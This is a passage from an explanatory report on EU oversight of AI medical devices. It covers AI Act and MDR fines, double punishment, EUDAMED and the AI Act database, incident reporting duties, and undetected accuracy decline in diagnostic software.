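Article 99 sets three levels of maximum fine. Each is a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the lower of the two applies.

The 2026 amendment extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. Mid-caps that breach the bans in Article 5 still face the higher cap.

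| Breach | Maximum | Large company, €2 billion turnover | Small mid-cap, €120 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €35 million |
| Most duties of providers, deployers and others | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3.6 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1.2 million |

The nodule software would fall under the middle level. For the large company, the cap is €60 million, because 3% of its €2 billion turnover is more than €15 million and the higher figure applies. For the mid-cap, the lower figure applies, so the cap is 3% of its €120 million turnover, or €3.6 million. Before the amendment, the mid-cap's maximum would have been €15 million, an eighth of its annual turnover.

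Actual fines can be much lower. Under Article 99(7), authorities must consider all relevant circumstances, such as how many people were affected, how much damage they suffered, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, whether it reported the problem itself and what it did to limit the harm. Hospitals can also be fined for breaching their duties as deployers, but each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

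The AI Act does not directly give national authorities the power to impose periodic penalty payments, so they depend on national law for it. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with certain decisions.

### Fines under device law, and the bar on double punishment

The MDR doesn't set the size of fines. Article 113 only requires member states to lay down penalties that are "effective, proportionate, and dissuasive", so the maximum depends on the country. Germany's 2020 law implementing the MDR set it at €30,000 for administrative offences, though it treats some serious breaches as crimes. For the large company in the table, the AI Act's maximum would be 2,000 times the German one.

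The same fault can breach both the MDR and the AI Act. For example, software that misses nodules in women may not be accurate enough under the MDR and may also breach the AI Act's rules on data and accuracy. Article 99(7) requires an authority to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same act or omission. The authority may then reduce or waive its own fine, but it can still impose one.

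Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights goes further and prohibits trying or punishing someone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence. Severe administrative fines can count as criminal for this purpose. The Court of Justice's 2022 *bpost* judgment nevertheless allows two sets of proceedings over the same facts, but only if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims, clear rules make the duplication foreseeable, the authorities coordinate closely, and the penalties together match the seriousness of the offence.

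Recital 32 of the amending regulation takes a similar approach to overlaps between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but no recital does this for device law. A manufacturer could argue that it is being punished under both laws for the same inaccurate software. The authority could answer that selling an inaccurate device and failing to check the training data are separate acts, or that the AI Act also protects against discrimination, which is not the purpose of the MDR.

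Where one authority enforces both laws, it can avoid much of this dispute by handling both breaches in a single case. If the breaches are handled separately, the order of decisions matters. If a German authority imposed a €20,000 fine under device law and that decision became final, the manufacturer could invoke it against a later AI Act fine in the millions. The bar on double punishment doesn't cover corrective measures, so the authority can still order a correction or recall after imposing a fine.

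## What do EUDAMED, the AI Act database and incident reports tell the authority?

In the nodule case, a hospital told the authority about the fault. The authority also has three regular sources: EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database; the AI Act's register of high-risk systems; and the reports that manufacturers must file after serious incidents. None of them gives it a list of the AI medical devices on sale in its country.

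### EUDAMED

EUDAMED has six modules. Parts of it ran far behind schedule, so the EU amended the MDR and IVDR to let the modules start one at a time, as Mondaq's *New medical device and IVD registration and transparency requirements* explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *EUDAMED modules compulsory from May 2026* (2026), the Commission confirmed after an independent audit that four modules worked. Those four became mandatory on 28 May 2026.

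| Module | Who enters the data | Who can see them | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Manufacturers, their EU representatives, importers | Public | Since 28 May 2026 |
| Devices | Manufacturers | Public | Since 28 May 2026 for new models |
| Notified bodies and certificates | Mainly notified bodies | Mostly public | Since 28 May 2026 for new certificates |
| Market surveillance | Authorities | Authorities | Since 28 May 2026 |
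| Vigilance (incidents) | Manufacturers and authorities | Authorities, with partial access for others | Still to come |
| Clinical studies | Sponsors of the studies and authorities | Mostly public | Still to come |

An authority can use the first three modules to find out who makes a device, what risk class it is in, which notified body certified it and where in the EU it is sold. The fourth lets authorities share the results of their checks. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported in August 2026 that the notified bodies' trade group had asked for access to more of the database, so that notified bodies could supervise manufacturers according to risk, as the device reform proposes.

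DNV's *EUDAMED mandatory use* gives 28 November 2026 as the final registration deadline for models already on the market. In theory, every model still on sale has been in the database since then. It is too early to know how complete the entries are, and notified bodies have longer to add older certificates. Manufacturers do not normally have to register models they stopped selling before 28 May 2026, so software that hospitals installed years ago may be missing.

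Annex VI to the MDR lists the data that manufacturers must enter in EUDAMED, such as whether a device is sterile, contains latex or includes human tissue. It does not require them to state whether the device contains AI. Each device also has a product code, which helps an authority find software for a given purpose, but a program that follows fixed rules can have the same product code as one that uses a neural network. A device needs a new identifier when a new algorithm changes its performance, so the authority can see that there is a new version but not what changed.

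An authority that wants a list of AI devices will have to compile its own. It could ask the notified bodies, which from August 2028 must check devices against the AI Act's requirements.

### The AI Act database

Most AI medical devices will not appear in the AI Act database. The European Commission's *Article 49* page sets out the registration duty, which covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as tools for selecting job applicants. A device that is high-risk only through product law falls under Annex I, so its manufacturer does not have to register it there.

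For each system it covers, the database will hold the provider's details, the system's purpose and status, and a short description of the data it uses and how it works. Most of this will be public under the text on the European Commission's *Article 71* page.

The AI Act database is not yet in operation. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the European Commission would set it up only in the second half of 2027. A trial version is online, and in August 2026 the Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page showed 23 entries that look like test data, including an "AI Agriculture Monitor" filed under access to essential services.

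Henning also pointed out that the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties but left the date of Article 49 unchanged. This could mean that companies had to register by 2 August 2026. That reading is weak because no system is high-risk until December 2027, so none yet meets the condition for registration.

### A triage system that needs both databases

The exception is a device with a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage under point 5(d). For example, class IIb software that ranks patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency is high-risk both as a device and as a listed use.

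The two routes normally lead to different assessments, because the provider checks its own system for most Annex III uses, while a class IIb device needs a notified body. Under Article 43(3), as amended by the European Union in 2026, device law prevails, so the notified body assesses the software under the MDR and checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. The MDCG (2025) and the AI Board had already reached this conclusion in their joint FAQ, using emergency triage as the example.

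Triage is a listed use, so the earlier start date of December 2027 applies. The notified body may not have its designation under the AI Act by then. A body designated under device law can still check the AI requirements if its notification included an assessment of its independence and expertise in AI, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

It is less clear whether the manufacturer must also register the software in the AI Act database. According to the FAQ, "Annex I alone should prevail" where both annexes apply. Recital 131 of the AI Act likewise describes registration as a duty for high-risk systems other than those in products covered by existing EU product law. A manufacturer could conclude that registering in EUDAMED is enough.

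The wording of the law is against that conclusion. The FAQ makes its statement in an answer about conformity assessment, and the 2026 amendment settled only the assessment procedure. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III and makes no exception for devices, and a recital cannot override an article. The manufacturer should therefore register in both databases, with the following entries:

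| Who | EUDAMED | AI Act database |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Itself and the device | Itself and the system, with the declaration of conformity and instructions for use |
| Notified body | The certificate | Nothing |
| Public hospital | Nothing | Itself and its use of the system, with a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment |
| Private hospital not acting for a public authority | Nothing | Nothing |
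| Device authority | Results of its checks and its measures | Nothing |

The public hospital's entry is the most useful addition for the authority, because EUDAMED shows the countries where a device is sold but not the hospitals that use it. If the triage software proved faulty, the authority could contact the registered hospitals directly.

The trial version of the AI Act database does not seem to allow for AI medical devices. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page tells providers to supply a notified body's certificate only for biometric systems, although a class IIb triage device also has one.

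A provider can also argue that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk under that annex, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider must still register the system, but the European Commission's *Annex 8* page shows that the 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the entry. An authority that doubts the claim has to ask for the provider's assessment. Even if this argument succeeded for the triage software, the software would still be high-risk as a class IIb device.

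### Reports of harm to health

Incident reports are more likely than either database to reveal a fault. For harm to health, manufacturers report under Articles 87 to 92 of the MDR, and the IVDR has matching rules for diagnostics. A serious incident is one that led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Indirect harm counts, so a missed tumour can qualify if it delays treatment. The manufacturer must report as soon as it establishes that its device caused the incident or may have done so. The latest dates, counted from when it learns of the incident, are:

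- 2 days for a serious public health threat
- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The manufacturer must then investigate and send the authority its findings. It must also report recalls and other corrective actions taken for safety reasons. Doctors and patients can report suspected incidents to the authority themselves.

Manufacturers do not need to report less serious incidents individually, but Article 88 requires them to report a statistically significant increase in the number or severity of these incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks.

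Until the vigilance module becomes mandatory, these reports go through national systems. An authority may therefore learn late that hospitals in another country have had the same problem.

### Reports of fundamental rights breaches

Article 73 of the AI Act has its own reporting duty, with similar deadlines. For medical devices, paragraph 10 limits this duty to infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The manufacturer would therefore report the nodules missed in women under the MDR. It would need to file a report under the AI Act for the worklist that puts one ethnic group last, normally within 15 days. For a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states, the deadline would be two days.

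The report goes to whichever authority the member state has chosen to receive it. If that is not the device authority, the two will have to share what they receive. The bodies that protect fundamental rights must also be told, which gives an equality body a reason to request the documents.

The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* that September, and no final version appears to have followed. The draft describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. It would require a report even when the AI system caused the harm only indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* cites the draft's example of an incorrect medical analysis, although patient harm from a medical device would fall under the MDR. Hospitals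 and other deployers would have 24 hours to inform the provider of an incident, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

Authorities will probably receive few of these reports about devices. A missed tumour eventually shows up in the patient, but a biased worklist becomes visible only when someone compares waiting times between groups. The manufacturer will often lack the data to do this. To file a report, it would also have to reach the legal conclusion that its own product had infringed someone's rights, and few companies will do that quickly.

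### Faults that nobody reports

Both reporting duties depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong, but AI software can lose accuracy gradually, for example because a hospital buys new scanners or starts to treat a different mix of patients. Suppose the nodule software finds 90% of nodules at first, but only 84% two years later. For every 1,000 nodules, it now misses 160 instead of 100. Each additional miss looks like an ordinary error, because the manufacturer never promised that the software would find every nodule.

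The duty to report trends helps only if someone has counted the findings the software missed. To do that, a hospital would have to compare old scans with later diagnoses, and few are likely to do this routinely. The automatic logs that the AI Act requires can help trace what the software did, but they do not by themselves show whether it was right.

The manufacturer is the party most likely to have evidence of the decline. Under the MDR, the manufacturer of class IIa software must update a safety report at least every two years, but the authority sees this report only on request. Article 72 of the AI Act will require manufacturers of high-risk devices to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Where relevant, they will also have to examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, which the MDCG considers the major change from existing monitoring. The Commission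 must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

These rules should produce better evidence, but the authority will not receive it automatically. It will have to look for a gradual decline in accuracy, for instance by asking every manufacturer of nodule software for recent accuracy figures, broken down by hospital and patient group.

Tools that hospitals build for their own use are even harder for the authority to detect. They need no EUDAMED registration, and a tool without an Annex III use is not registered in the AI Act database either. The normal duty to report incidents under the MDR does not apply to in-house tools. The AI Board and the MDCG have promised further guidance on them.

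### Should there be a single register?

Articles 49 and 71 do not provide for any link between the two databases, and the 2026 amendment did not add one.

A single register would let an authority list all AI devices on its market. If a flaw turned up in a general-purpose model, the authority could find every device built on it, provided the register recorded which model each device uses. The manufacturer of the triage software would enter its data only once. A public list of AI devices is feasible, since the US Food and Drug Administration has published one for years.

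But the two databases have little in common. EUDAMED identifies individual device models and their certificates, while the AI Act database also has to cover recruitment software and police systems, some of them in a non-public section. Both projects are late, and merging them would probably delay them further. If the device reform moves devices to Section B, the AI Act's registration and incident reporting duties will no longer apply to them, so a merged register would lose much of its purpose.

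Adding a yes-or-no question about AI to EUDAMED, with a link to the AI Act database for the few devices in both, would give authorities most of the benefit at much lower cost. This may not need a new law, because Article 27(10) of the MDR lets the Commission update parts of the list of device data through delegated acts. The answers would still depend on what each manufacturer counts as an AI system, and older statistical software can be hard to classify.
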